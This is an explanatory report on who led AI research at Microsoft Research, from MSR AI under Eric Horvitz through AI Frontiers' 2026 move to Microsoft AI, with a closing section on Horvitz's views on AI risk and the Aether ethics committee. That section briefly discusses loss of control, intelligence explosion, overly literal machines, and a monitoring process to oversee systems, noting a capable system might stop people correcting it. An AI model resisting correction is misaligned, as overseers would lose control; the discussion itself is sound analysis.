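# Who led AI research at Microsoft Research, from MSR AI to AI Frontiers

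## What was Microsoft Research AI, and who ran it?

Microsoft Research AI (MSR AI) was the dedicated AI unit of Microsoft Research, Microsoft's research organisation. Eric Horvitz led it from July 2017, under Harry Shum, who headed the company's AI and Research Group until November 2019. In March 2020 Horvitz became Microsoft's first Chief Scientific Officer, and Peter Lee took over the laboratories. Ece Kamar leads a newer lab, AI Frontiers, which Microsoft Research founded in October 2023. GeekWire reported that Lee handed Microsoft Research to Igor Tsyganskiy in March 2026. Lee has since announced that he is leaving the company (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*). According to a notice on the lab's page (Microsoft Research, *AI Frontiers*), AI Frontiers moved in September 2026 from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, the division that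 builds the company's own models and consumer AI products.

### Research inside a software company

Richard Rashid founded Microsoft Research in 1991 with Nathan Myhrvold and Microsoft's co-founder Bill Gates, and he ran it until 2013. AI was part of the plan from the start. Weinberger, who interviewed Horvitz in 2017, wrote in *Microsoft is forming a grand army of experts* that Gates wanted computers that could see, hear and talk to their users. Microsoft Research has its largest laboratory in Redmond, Washington, where Microsoft has its headquarters, and others in cities including Beijing, Bangalore, Montreal, New York and Cambridge, England.

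Its staff work more like a university department than a software team. They publish papers, release code and pass ideas to the engineers who build Microsoft's products. DeepSpeed, a library for spreading the training of a large model over many machines, is an example of both routes. Microsoft describes it as open-source software that came out of Microsoft Research. A product division, by contrast, has to consider customers and revenue when deciding which technical bets are sensible. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher who left Microsoft in 2026, has argued that scaling (training ever larger models) has more predictable business returns than research. *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives his reasoning.

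The head of a research organisation therefore has a different job from a product executive. The head chooses whom to hire, which problems to back and how to group people from different fields, and has a large say in how freely they publish. The difference is probably easiest to see in hiring. In an undated job advert on the recruitment site Hired, MSR AI sought candidates with a strong publication record at leading international venues and a proven ability to do independent research, roughly what a university would look for. The head has less control over computing power, because large models need the machines of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which a research head does not run. The head can decide how researchers use their share of those machines, but the size of that share presumably depends on more senior executives.

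### The AI and Research Group, 2016

In 2016 Microsoft moved its researchers much closer to its products. On 29 September it announced the AI and Research Group, a division that combined Microsoft Research with the teams behind the search engine Bing and the voice assistant Cortana, along with two other engineering teams, Information Platform and Ambient Computing and Robotics (Microsoft, 2016). According to GeekWire, chief executive Satya Nadella made the group a fourth engineering division alongside Office, Windows and Cloud & Enterprise.

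Microsoft asked the new division to build agents such as Cortana, put AI features into every application, offer the same features to outside developers as services, and build an AI supercomputer on Azure. These were all product or infrastructure goals. Basic research continued in the division, but most of the work there served customers directly.

The headcount was a little vague from the beginning. In the headline of its release, Microsoft said Shum would lead more than 5,000 people in total. In the body, it said the research organisation would join "more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers" who worked on AI products, which suggests the researchers were additional. By July 2017 Microsoft put the division at about 7,500 people, and GeekWire later reported 8,000 at the end of its first year. Microsoft Research had perhaps a thousand people at the time, so researchers were a small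 minority on any of these counts.

Shum had worked in both research and product development. He has a doctorate in robotics and made his name in computer vision, which is about getting machines to interpret images. He joined Microsoft Research in 1996, helped to launch its Beijing laboratory two years later, and led the development of Bing's search product from 2007 to 2013. By 2016 he was running Microsoft Research and had widened its remit to include incubation, which means developing early ideas into products or businesses. He described his job as making Microsoft Research "even more of a value-creation engine" for the company and its industry. This product-focused view of the laboratory helps to explain the shape of the unit he announced ten months later.

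### The launch of MSR AI, July 2017

Shum presented MSR AI in London on 12 July 2017, at an event held partly to mark twenty years of Microsoft's laboratory in Cambridge, England. Microsoft called MSR AI a "research and incubation hub" within the research organisation. Its tasks were to work on some of the hardest problems in AI and to get the results into products faster. The unit was based in Redmond and had about 100 researchers, which Weinberger put at a tenth of Microsoft Research's staff. They made up about one in seventy-five people in the whole AI and Research Group.

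The main idea behind the unit was that AI research had split into too many separate specialisms, including machine learning, perception, reasoning and natural language processing (getting computers to handle ordinary human language). In a Bloomberg interview that TechCentral carried, Horvitz said "a tremendous amount of centrifugal force" had pulled the field apart. He said people who worked on vision rarely talked to people who worked on language. MSR AI was to bring them together on shared goals. Horvitz also planned to hire from fields outside computer science, such as cognitive psychology, and to work with the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

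Microsoft gave machine reading as its example of what the combination could achieve. A machine reading system finds information in text and answers questions about it. A doctor might use one to find the important passage in thousands of documents. Doing this well takes both language processing and deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), so neither group of specialists could easily do it alone.

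Accounts differ widely on how ambitious MSR AI's larger goal was. Weinberger wrote that a major long-term goal was to build "general AI", which he explained as a machine that would think and reason like a human. Bloomberg described a more modest goal of a single system that could handle a wide range of tasks, such as planning a drive across a city, reducing someone's tax bill and understanding sarcasm. Microsoft wrote of tools that could apply what they learned on one task to another and had some common sense about the world, and it conceded that existing AI fell far short of a child's ability to understand her surroundings.

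Horvitz gave the most careful account of the unit's aims. The week after the London event, he opened the Faculty Summit, a Microsoft conference for academics, and wrote about the unit that day in *Faculty Summit 2017 focuses on technical breakthroughs and societal influences*. MSR AI hoped to develop "a deeper understanding of methods that could support more general artificial intelligence" (Horvitz, 2017). It also hoped to augment human cognition by building tools that help people think. The example he gave Weinberger was a spreadsheet that catches an error in a formula before the user makes it. Horvitz's wording is probably the best guide to the unit's purpose because he ran it. He promised research on generality and a good deal of useful software, but not a human-level machine.

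Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Debuts AI Unit to Take on Tricky Questions*, called MSR AI "roughly analogous" to DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The Bloomberg report listed DeepMind among MSR AI's new competitors, along with Google Brain, OpenAI and a small Czech company, GoodAI. All of these groups wanted to build systems that could do more than one thing, but MSR AI and DeepMind were organised quite differently. DeepMind was a separate research company under Alphabet, whereas MSR AI was a group of a hundred people inside a research organisation, which was itself part of a division that also ran a search engine. Many of the hundred already worked for Microsoft, so the launch was largely a regrouping of existing staff.

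Microsoft emphasized ethics at the launch. It wrote that people should be able to understand how AI tools work and what data they rely on, and that the tools should be as inclusive and unbiased as possible. On the same day, it announced Aether, an internal advisory committee on AI and ethics chaired by Horvitz, and a design guide to help its engineers build systems that support people without making them feel obsolete. The company also wrote that it had neither the ability nor the wish to "put the brakes on" progress in AI, though it wanted to make its advances responsibly.

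The ethics Microsoft presented in London was mostly about fairness, explanation and who benefits. Microsoft did not mention loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, in its announcement. Horvitz went somewhat further at the Faculty Summit. He ended his talk on responsibility, and in his post he warned of "rough edges and adverse outcomes" and of inadvertent effects, even from the systems and methods that researchers were most optimistic about. He also wanted social scientists, psychologists, ethicists, lawyers and economists to work with computer scientists on these questions.

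### Horvitz's position

Horvitz, who holds a doctorate and a medical degree from Stanford University, had been at Microsoft since 1993. His early research was on bounded rationality, the study of how to make the best decision with limited time, information and computing power. A doctor in an emergency, like a computer, cannot work through every possible diagnosis before acting. Horvitz used probability and decision theory to work out when further thinking is worth the time and computing power it takes, and he helped make those tools respectable in AI. He later studied how people and machines can divide a task between them, and the interest in augmenting human cognition comes from that work. From 2007 to 2009 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society.

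Horvitz's management titles in 2017 are confusing. Weinberger called him director of Microsoft Research Labs in the text of his article and managing director of the Redmond lab in a picture caption. Horvitz signed his Faculty Summit post as "Technical Fellow and Managing Director". Technical fellow is a senior rank for scientists and engineers. The Partnership on AI, a body that Microsoft and its rivals set up to discuss the ethics of AI, listed him as director of Microsoft Research, although Shum headed the whole organisation and Horvitz ran laboratories within it.

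Microsoft's announcement of MSR AI did not name a head. The clearest report from the time is in Research Live (2017), a trade news site, which said Horvitz would lead the unit. His interviews from that week are consistent with this. He therefore had two overlapping jobs, directing laboratories with several hundred researchers in many fields besides AI and leading the hundred in Redmond who made up MSR AI. Horvitz reported to Shum, who reported to Nadella. On ethics he had a more direct route, because Aether reported straight to Nadella.

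MSR AI took in whole research groups. The Machine Learning and Optimization group, which designed learning algorithms and worked on the mathematics behind them, appeared under the unit's name in *Microsoft Research AI*, a profile by the media company WebsEdge. A second undated advert, Hired's *Principal Researcher*, gave MSR AI's scope as "theory, applications and policy". Policy is unusual in an advert for machine-learning researchers, and it fits what Horvitz had told the academics at the Faculty Summit.

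### How the arrangement ended

Shum was the first to leave. In November 2019 Microsoft confirmed that he would go on 1 February 2020, after 23 years at the company. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, immediately took over Shum's duties, including leading Microsoft Research, while keeping his existing job. BNN Bloomberg reported that Shum would stay on as an adviser to Nadella and Gates.

On 11 March 2020, Microsoft named Horvitz its first Chief Scientific Officer and gave his previous job to Lee, who had been running the company's healthcare business. Lee kept his healthcare responsibilities and also took on several teams that incubated new businesses, according to GeekWire, so his job was broader than Horvitz's had been. A CNBC summary on Microsoft Research's news page described the change as "unifying parts of Microsoft Research under one person". GeekWire later dated Lee's start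 as head of Microsoft Research to September 2022, but it had clearly reported in March 2020 that he was taking over then.

In his new role, Horvitz would advise the whole company on science and its effects on society, and he no longer managed the laboratories. Redmond Magazine's *Former Microsoft Research Director Becomes Its First Chief Scientific Officer* (2020) quoted his LinkedIn post, which said the role's focus was "to provide cross-company leadership on advances and trends related to scientific matters". He was still chief scientific officer in January 2024, when he signed a post on Microsoft's company blog.

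It is much less clear what became of MSR AI. GeekWire's report on the March 2020 changes does not mention the unit. Microsoft does not seem to have announced that it was closing, renaming or merging MSR AI, and no source gives an end date. The record shows only that Horvitz ran the unit from July 2017 and gave up managing the laboratories around it in March 2020.

Most likely, the Redmond laboratory absorbed the unit's groups and people stopped using the name. MSR AI had hired deep-learning researchers under its own name, and in 2026 Microsoft Research's *Deep Learning Group* appears under the Redmond lab. So does Microsoft Research's *Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group*, which still lists both Horvitz and Kamar. This is weak evidence, because staff pages go out of date and neither group's page shows where the group sat in 2018. It seems fairly safe to rule out that AI Frontiers is MSR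 AI under a new name. An earlier version of the lab's page, Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*, dates its founding to October 2023, more than three years after Horvitz had moved on.

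## Who led AI research after MSR AI, and what happened to AI Frontiers?

Peter Lee took over Microsoft's research laboratories from Horvitz in March 2020 and ran them for six years. His successor is Igor Tsyganskiy, the company's head of security. Under Lee, Kamar's lab, AI Frontiers, did much of the work on new models and on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing or running code. Since the lab moved to Microsoft AI, one of its founders has left and declared it over, but Microsoft says its research continues.

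### Lee's route to the top of Microsoft Research

Lee spent more than two decades at Carnegie Mellon University, where he headed the computer science department. He helped develop proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a mathematical proof that it is safe to run, which the receiving computer can check instead of relying on the sender. He then set up a technology office at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. In one project there, he had crowds of volunteers search for red weather balloons to study how people organise online. Microsoft (2010) announced in July that he would become managing director of the Redmond laboratory in the autumn, reporting to Richard Rashid.

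By 2017 Horvitz was running the Redmond laboratory. Lee went on to lead Microsoft Healthcare, which Microsoft described at the time as a new organisation for applying AI and cloud computing to medicine.

GeekWire's later date for the start of Lee's time in charge, September 2022, is probably when he got a new title. Stackforce's *Peter Lee*, a career profile that looks like a copy of his LinkedIn page, lists him as "President, Microsoft Research" from September 2022 to March 2026. The profile is a poor source, with almost nothing on his first twelve years at the company, but descriptions of his work also suggest a new title rather than a new job. A Microsoft podcast from the Covid-19 period introduced him under the heading "Research & Incubations", which fits the combined job he took on in 2020. The National Academy of Medicine's *Peter Lee, PhD* calls him president and describes much the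 same job: nine laboratories and a handful of incubation teams, the largest of them in healthcare.

He may also have taken over some laboratories in 2022, if CNBC was right that the 2020 change covered only parts of Microsoft Research. Either way, he was in charge when AI Frontiers began.

### Why researchers wanted a new lab

The fullest account of the founding comes from John Langford, a founding member of Microsoft's New York laboratory and the main developer of Vowpal Wabbit, a machine-learning program first released in 2007. Langford (2026) writes in *The End of AI Frontiers* that the release of ChatGPT convinced him that Microsoft Research was too loosely organised to compete. He thought rival groups were putting far more support and focus behind their research, and that one person at Microsoft with a clever idea would probably finish late. The result would also be unconvincing, because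 a new method has to beat a strong baseline (a well-tuned version of the method it is meant to replace), and one person could not build strong enough baselines.

Several colleagues thought the same, and together they set up AI Frontiers inside Microsoft Research in October 2023. They wanted coherent projects with more people on each. Langford describes their way of choosing projects as "somewhere in the messy middle" between orders from above and researchers' own initiative. He admits that some disagreements were hard to settle and that a shortage of computing power often held the lab back. He is the only source for the lab's size, which he puts at about 50 people, half what MSR AI had at its launch.

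Rafah Hosn, who managed products for the lab, described a similar pressure in an undated Microsoft Research podcast. She said a team could once test an invention for three months and then take a year to turn it into a product, but now four other innovations would overtake it within three months. She wanted researchers to build something people could try while the research was still going on, and everyone in the lab to think like a product manager. Her account supports Langford's view of how fast the field was moving. His claim that Microsoft Research was too loosely organised is plausible but lacks similar support, and he wrote it three years later, after an unhappy ending.

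Kamar, who led the lab for frontier models, was a senior researcher in the Adaptive Systems and Interaction Group in January 2018. Around the release of GPT-4 she was deputy director of the Redmond laboratory, and Microsoft also listed her as a technical adviser to Aether. Her research was on AI systems that work reliably in the open world alongside people.

### What AI Frontiers produced

Most of the lab's well-known work was on agents. AutoGen is an open-source framework for building networks of agents that divide up a job. Tech Brew's *Microsoft researcher on the future of AI agents* (2024) credits Kamar's lab with developing it in late 2023, and reports that Microsoft turned it into a "low-code" studio, which businesses could use with little programming, the following year. The lab was founded only in October 2023, so work on AutoGen had probably started before then.

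Magentic-One, a later system, used several agents to carry out many kinds of complex tasks. Magentic Marketplace is a simulated market where researchers can watch agents deal with one another. Fara is a computer-use agent, a model that operates a computer on the user's behalf. Its first version was small and built for efficiency. The June 2026 paper on its successor, Fara-1.5, has fifteen authors, roughly the kind of organised effort Langford had wanted.

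The lab also counts Phi, a family of small language models, among its products, but shares the credit for it. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft Phi developer Sebastian Bubeck joins OpenAI*, one of the main authors was Sébastien Bubeck, Microsoft's vice president of generative AI research, who left for OpenAI. AgentInstruct, also on the lab's list, used agents to produce training material for other models.

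Langford and several colleagues in New York worked instead on the basic methods by which models learn. Dion is an optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training, and a later version, Dion3, improves on a well-known optimizer called Muon. Langford also co-wrote the paper on the Full Bandwidth Transformer, a redesign of the standard language-model architecture that gets more out of a model through recursion, feeding its intermediate results back into it. According to EconoTimes, the main result was that models of this design with one billion parameters did as well as, or nearly as well as, standard ones trained on about 50% more text. One billion parameters is very small by current standards, and gains in small models do not always carry over to large ones.

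The lab kept its code, including a tested program for training small models from scratch, in a repository open by default to all of Microsoft Research. Langford knew of at least three other attempts to build such a program, none of which shared its code this way. If he is right, the scattered effort he complained about in 2023 had continued.

### The shift towards agents

In November 2024 Microsoft Research said the lab's mission was to expand "the pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety". A Pareto frontier is the set of best available trade-offs, where improving one quality means giving up some of another. Expanding it could mean, for example, building a more capable model that is no less safe. The lab's three areas of work at the time were foundation models (large models that serve as a base for many uses), platforms for learning agents, and evaluation.

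By July 2026 the mission was almost entirely about agents. Microsoft Research wrote of looking at the world through an "agent-native lens", and all three research areas had agents in their names. They covered agents that keep learning over long tasks, making agents robust, and workplaces where agents and people work together. Evaluation was no longer a separate area, and the word "safety" no longer appeared in the mission. The closest concept was robustness, which the lab defined as consistent, trustworthy performance in real conditions. Robustness is narrower than safety, because an agent can reliably do something harmful.

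Even so, the lab still appeared to be working on safety. In April 2026 Kamar's Microsoft profile still listed the lab's aims as "capabilities, efficiency and control". In September the lab claimed pioneering work in safety research and red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft AI cannot have caused the change of emphasis, because the new mission was in place two months before the transfer. Hosn had already told the podcast that the lab's unifying idea was an agent that could do tasks for people in many areas of life.

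### The reorganisations of 2026

In March, Tsyganskiy became executive vice president of Microsoft Research while remaining global chief information security officer, a post he had held since December 2023. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that he was previously chief technology officer at the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and had held senior technology and product jobs at Salesforce and SAP. Unlike Shum and Lee, who had made their names as researchers, Tsyganskiy had built his career in technology management. For the security job, he has two operating security chiefs reporting to him, according to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense*. When he took over the laboratories, he wrote that foundational research was essential to Microsoft's success and that turning it into "real-world impact" was just as important.

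Lee became president of Microsoft Science, which covers the physical, biological and medical sciences. He said the role was meant to "reduce my management responsibilities" and leave him more time for technical work, starting with AI simulations of patients, populations and laboratories.

Microsoft AI was also changing. Microsoft had set up the division in March 2024 under Mustafa Suleyman, formerly of DeepMind and the start-up Inflection. Several of Inflection's leading staff came with him, according to MSPoweruser's *Jay Parikh, former Meta exec, helms Microsoft's new AI division*. At first, an agreement with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing artificial general intelligence itself. After that restriction ended, Suleyman launched an effort in November 2025 to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, a very powerful AI designed to serve humanity. In March 2026, in Microsoft's *Announcing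 Copilot leadership update*, Nadella praised his commitment to "advancing the frontiers of model science". By June, Suleyman was presenting seven new in-house models, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Microsoft now had a second, much larger group doing some of the same work as AI Frontiers.

It put the two together in early September, and Microsoft Research posted the notice on the lab's page on the 14th. Tsyganskiy had been running Microsoft Research for about six months by then, so the lab left during his tenure, not Lee's. Who made the decision is unclear.

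Stiffler (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, that Lee was leaving the company. Lee told Herrera that he expected to advise the Mercedes Formula 1 team on AI, on a one-year contract with an option for a second. Several other senior executives left Microsoft that year, and nothing connects Lee's exit with the transfer of AI Frontiers. Langford published his post on 6 November.

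### Langford's complaint and Microsoft's answer

Langford concedes that merging two AI groups could make sense, because each was ahead of the other in places and a combined group could concentrate its effort. He objects to the people in charge, Microsoft AI's former Inflection leaders, whose core philosophy he describes as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He accepts that bigger models make better predictions, but says that most of the work in an organisation that only scales is collecting and refining data, which was far from what his group did.

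He also thinks the policy is bad business, even if its returns are predictable. Experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, suggest that a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer might match a model twice its size. That could roughly halve the cost of training and running a model, in an industry whose investments he puts at close to a trillion dollars. This is the strongest part of his argument, partly because he didn't run the experiments himself. But it depends on the gain holding up in the largest models, and Langford has an obvious stake in the method.

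His other charges are harder to check. He writes that Microsoft moved the lab without its consent, that there was "plenty of evidence" Microsoft AI did not want the newcomers, and that he could not get his innovations used there, or even seriously considered. His account is the only source for these claims, and he does not describe the evidence. He had also spent at most about two months in the division when he wrote. The lab's agent research had reached customers before, through AutoGen's studio for businesses, but that was under the old arrangement and is weak evidence about newer work on training methods.

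The same experience put him off going back to Microsoft Research. He reasoned that if he could not get research into use from inside Microsoft AI, he would have even less chance from outside it. He also felt that Microsoft Research had broken its basic bargain with its staff, which was that good work would be rewarded.

Microsoft's account is much shorter. In its September notice, the lab said it would pursue the "same goal" of agent and model research at Microsoft AI, and called the division "a natural fit". It did not say how Microsoft had reached the decision or whether the researchers had agreed to it. Langford writes that AI Frontiers is "over", which, as EconoTimes pointed out, could mean either the group he helped to organise or the whole lab.

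Both accounts could be largely true if the agent projects continued and the New York work did not. The lab's own lists slightly support this. In July it named Dion among its past work, but the September notice repeated AutoGen, Fara, Phi and the Magentic projects and left Dion out. This is thin evidence because the notice was only a few paragraphs long.

Microsoft AI's leaders express support for research. Suleyman said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that he was looking for people with "more fundamental research capabilities". He told Fortune (2025) that he wanted a culture devoted to "the absolute frontier", which the magazine took to mean the frontier of AI research. The division's hiring partly supports his statements. GeekWire reported that Microsoft AI had recruited Ali Farhadi and two colleagues, Hajishirzi and Krishna, all researchers who build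 and advance AI models. Farhadi had been chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle research institute known for open-source models.

Farhadi now heads the Superintelligence team, which builds Microsoft AI's own models. In late August, days before the merger, he told GeekWire that the next contests in AI would be more about cost, reliability, specialisation and deployment than about building larger models. He argued that for a lot of business work, a narrower model can match a bigger one at a fraction of the cost. This view is hard to reconcile with a philosophy of scaling alone, and Farhadi did not come from Inflection.

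Farhadi gives Langford less of an answer on research. His example of a specialised model was a healthcare model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic from the clinic's own clinical data, which is close to the data-centred work Langford had described. Farhadi also said that his team left aside many things it ought to do in order to keep a "laser focus" on its main mission. Work on a promising but unproven training method might well be among them. So "scaling-only" is probably too strong, but the complaint that Microsoft AI has little room for open-ended research is easier to believe.

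It is also unclear whether Farhadi's team will publish as openly as AI Frontiers, which prided itself on releasing its papers and code. Farhadi called himself "a big advocate of open source", but GeekWire saw no sign that his team would release its models openly in the near term.

### Kamar's present position

Langford writes that every other founding member of the lab's leadership "seems to have come to a similar conclusion". Kamar led the lab, so the remark may include her. But he names nobody and does not say whether the conclusion was to leave Microsoft or only that the new arrangement was bad. No published report appears to show that she has left.

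The latest evidence for her post is from 15 November 2026, when EconoTimes reported that the lab's page listed her as corporate vice president and lab director. This is not conclusive, because EconoTimes is a minor outlet and staff pages are often out of date, but on the available record she still leads AI Frontiers, now within Microsoft AI. Over the years, Microsoft has also called her "VP and Lab Director" and "Managing Director", and its *Ece Kamar posts* adds the rank of Distinguished Scientist, but the job seems to have stayed the same.

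### Units, leaders and titles

| Dates | Unit | Leader | Title or role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2010 to 2017 at the latest | Microsoft Research Redmond | Peter Lee | Managing director |
| September 2016 to November 2019 | AI and Research Group, including Microsoft Research | Harry Shum | Head of the division |
| July 2017 to March 2020 at the latest | Microsoft Research AI | Eric Horvitz | Head of the unit, alongside his role as a laboratory director |
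| From November 2019 | Microsoft Research | Kevin Scott | Chief technology officer, taking over Shum's duties |
| From March 2020 | Company-wide role | Eric Horvitz | Chief Scientific Officer |
| March 2020 to September 2022 | Microsoft Research laboratories and incubation teams | Peter Lee | Head of research and incubations |
| September 2022 to March 2026 | Microsoft Research | Peter Lee | President |
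| October 2023 to September 2026 | AI Frontiers, in Microsoft Research | Ece Kamar | Vice president and lab director; also managing director |
| From March 2024 | Microsoft AI | Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive |
| From March 2026 | Microsoft Research | Igor Tsyganskiy | Executive vice president; also global chief information security officer |
| From March 2026; departure reported 1 October 2026 | Microsoft Science | Peter Lee | President |
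| In post by August 2026 | Superintelligence team, in Microsoft AI | Ali Farhadi | Corporate vice president of AI |
| From September 2026 | AI Frontiers, in Microsoft AI | Ece Kamar (as listed in mid-November 2026) | Corporate vice president and lab director |

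## What has Eric Horvitz said about AI risk?

Eric Horvitz's public record on AI risk goes back to 2008, nine years before he took charge of MSR AI. For much of that time he thought that people were unlikely to lose control of AI but that scientists should study the possibility. In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 he warned that people might come to depend on systems they cannot guide.

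### The AAAI panel, 2008–09

As president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Horvitz convened a panel of leading researchers in 2008 to consider the future of their field. He chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider when AI might succeed and what would follow, including the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. It also asked the panel to report on the "myths and potential realities" of people's anxieties and to say whether researchers needed guidelines. The wording was a little reassuring, since it focused on people's anxieties as much as on the dangers.

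The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had discussed the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and had recently paused their own research, while AI had made "relatively graceful" progress that often disappointed its own scientists.

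One of the panel's three groups dealt with control. It reviewed the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which computers begin designing computers more intelligent than themselves. The panelists were generally sceptical about this and about any large-scale loss of control. They still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help researchers work out how likely one was.

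The group also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. That reassurance was premature if nobody had defined an intelligence explosion well enough to estimate its likelihood. Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* that the panel had seen "no high urgency for immediate action", but that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds within five years. He thought the main reason was that machine perception had finally started to work.

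### A small and distant risk, 2014–17

In 2014 Horvitz persuaded Stanford University to host a programme that would study AI and society every five years for a century. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) listed loss of control as one of the programme's eighteen topics. He asked whether it was possible, how it might happen and what research would make it less likely. But he also wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted", and worried that they might slow or stop valuable research. He expected the harm from delays in getting useful AI into hospitals, schools and transport to continue to outweigh the concerns people had voiced.

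Two of the other topics, privacy and democracy, look more important now than they probably did then. Horvitz asked about machines that infer people's beliefs, habits and weaknesses, under privacy, and about systems trained to persuade people by stealth, under democracy. He came back to both ideas twelve years later.

Horvitz was at his most confident in January 2015. Stephen Hawking had recently told the BBC that AI could end the human race, and the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* contrasted Horvitz's view with Hawking's. "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen," Horvitz said of the worry that people would lose control of some kinds of intelligence. He reasoned that "we will be very proactive" in how we use AI systems, but he offered little evidence for this prediction about how carefully people will behave. The only concern he acknowledged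 was privacy.

By October he was more guarded. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) argued that an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists knew about computational complexity, which limits how well any algorithm can learn and reason. They conceded that no formal work had explored the question deeply, and that a system redesigning itself might still make significant jumps in ability. They also pointed out that an autonomous program wouldn't need to be very intelligent to do great harm if people gave it access to financial markets or large weapons systems without careful oversight.

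Thomas Dietterich, then AAAI's president, and Horvitz concluded that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control over AI, even if they judged the risk "very small and far in the future". They put more weight on five nearer-term problems: software bugs, cyberattacks, machines that follow instructions too literally, confused handovers between machines and people, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. As an example of a machine being too literal, they described a self-driving car that is told to get to the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles an hour. They thought many stories of out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this problem.

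That comparison presents a remote fear as a problem engineers already have. It may also understate the danger, because a far more capable system, unlike a car, might be able to stop people from correcting it. To guard against systems going wrong, the two authors suggested a second process that would watch the first, check it against its designer's intentions and step in if necessary.

Horvitz did move from "I don't think that's going to happen" to describing a small risk that scientists must work on. The setting probably explains some of the change, since the first was a remark in a video and the second was in a co-authored article in a professional journal. He still kept some distance from the subject in July 2017. Two days before the London launch of MSR AI, the Computing Community Consortium (2017) posted an extract from his editorial in *Science*, in which he wrote that "some fear" superintelligence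 and loss of control, "echoing themes from age-old stories".

### Aether and the sales Microsoft turned down

Horvitz did most of his practical work on risk at Microsoft through Aether, the advisory committee he chaired. According to the *Aether Committee* page on his website, he founded it in 2016 with Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Microsoft did not announce the committee until July 2017, and Fortune (2018) still called it a "key new unit" the following March. The page also treats 2017 as the committee's first year, so Horvitz and Smith most likely agreed on it in 2016 and it began work some months later.

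In 2017 one of Aether's working groups wrote criteria for "sensitive uses" of AI. A product or service counted as sensitive if its use or misuse had a significant probability of doing any of the following:

- causing someone serious physical or psychological injury
- damaging someone's legal position or life opportunities, such as access to credit, work or housing
- restricting or undermining someone's human rights

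Sensitive projects went to a review committee before deployment. Its members examined the case, looked at their earlier decisions and wrote guidance for the product team. They passed new or difficult cases to the full Aether committee. Aether took unresolved questions to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and the trade-offs of each.

Aether's power was therefore advisory, but Horvitz insisted it was real. "This committee has teeth," he told a conference at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018. Boyle (2018) quoted him in *Microsoft is turning down some sales over AI ethics* as saying that "significant sales have been cut off". In other deals, Microsoft wrote limits into the terms, such as a ban on using its pattern-recognition technology for face recognition. CIO Dive wrote of lost sales to "potential customers" in a report that it later updated to clarify his comments,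 so Microsoft probably refused new business more often than it dropped existing clients.

Horvitz named no customers and gave no sums, so nobody outside the company can tell how large "significant" was. The claim is still fairly believable, because the face-recognition limit is specific and he was speaking on the record about his own employer's revenue. But it shows only that Aether could influence what Microsoft sold to particular customers. The criteria were about harm to individuals from particular applications. They would have been poor at screening for loss of control, which depends more on what a model can do than on who buys it.

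Aether also ran "Laser studies", in which experts from across the company spent weeks or months on an emerging technology. One examined OpenAI's GPT-4 months before its general release. By then the sensitive-use reviews had moved from Aether to the Office of Responsible AI, which Aether had helped set up in 2019 under Natasha Crampton, Aether's former chief counsel.

### The 2023 cuts to the ethics team

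In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's AI principles, and laid off its remaining members. The team was separate from both Aether and the Office of Responsible AI. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, it had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020, and Microsoft cut it to about seven in October 2022, moving most of the others elsewhere in the company.

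Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting that followed the October cut. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella were pressing very hard to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider, and he declined. He promised that the team would not disappear, but it later did.

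Former team members argued that product teams didn't know how to apply the principles the Office of Responsible AI wrote, and that their own team's job had been to show them how. They said the team warned in 2022 that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly, and suggested blocking artists' names as prompts. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

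Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, criticised the closure. Microsoft answered that it had been adding people to this work for six years, in product teams and the Office of Responsible AI, and that its overall investment was still growing. In a text carried in the Asian Development Bank's *How do we best govern AI?*, the company said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Microsoft had abandoned the work, but a weaker one to the former employees, who complained about losing the people who turned principles into designs.

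Platformer did not mention Horvitz, and nothing connects him with the decision. But the episode suggests a limit to the power he had attributed to Aether, since an advisory committee can do little if the executives it advises have decided to hurry. In 2018 caution meant losing some sales, but by late 2022 it meant losing time in a race with Google, and the pressure for speed came from Nadella, the chief executive to whom Aether had reported.

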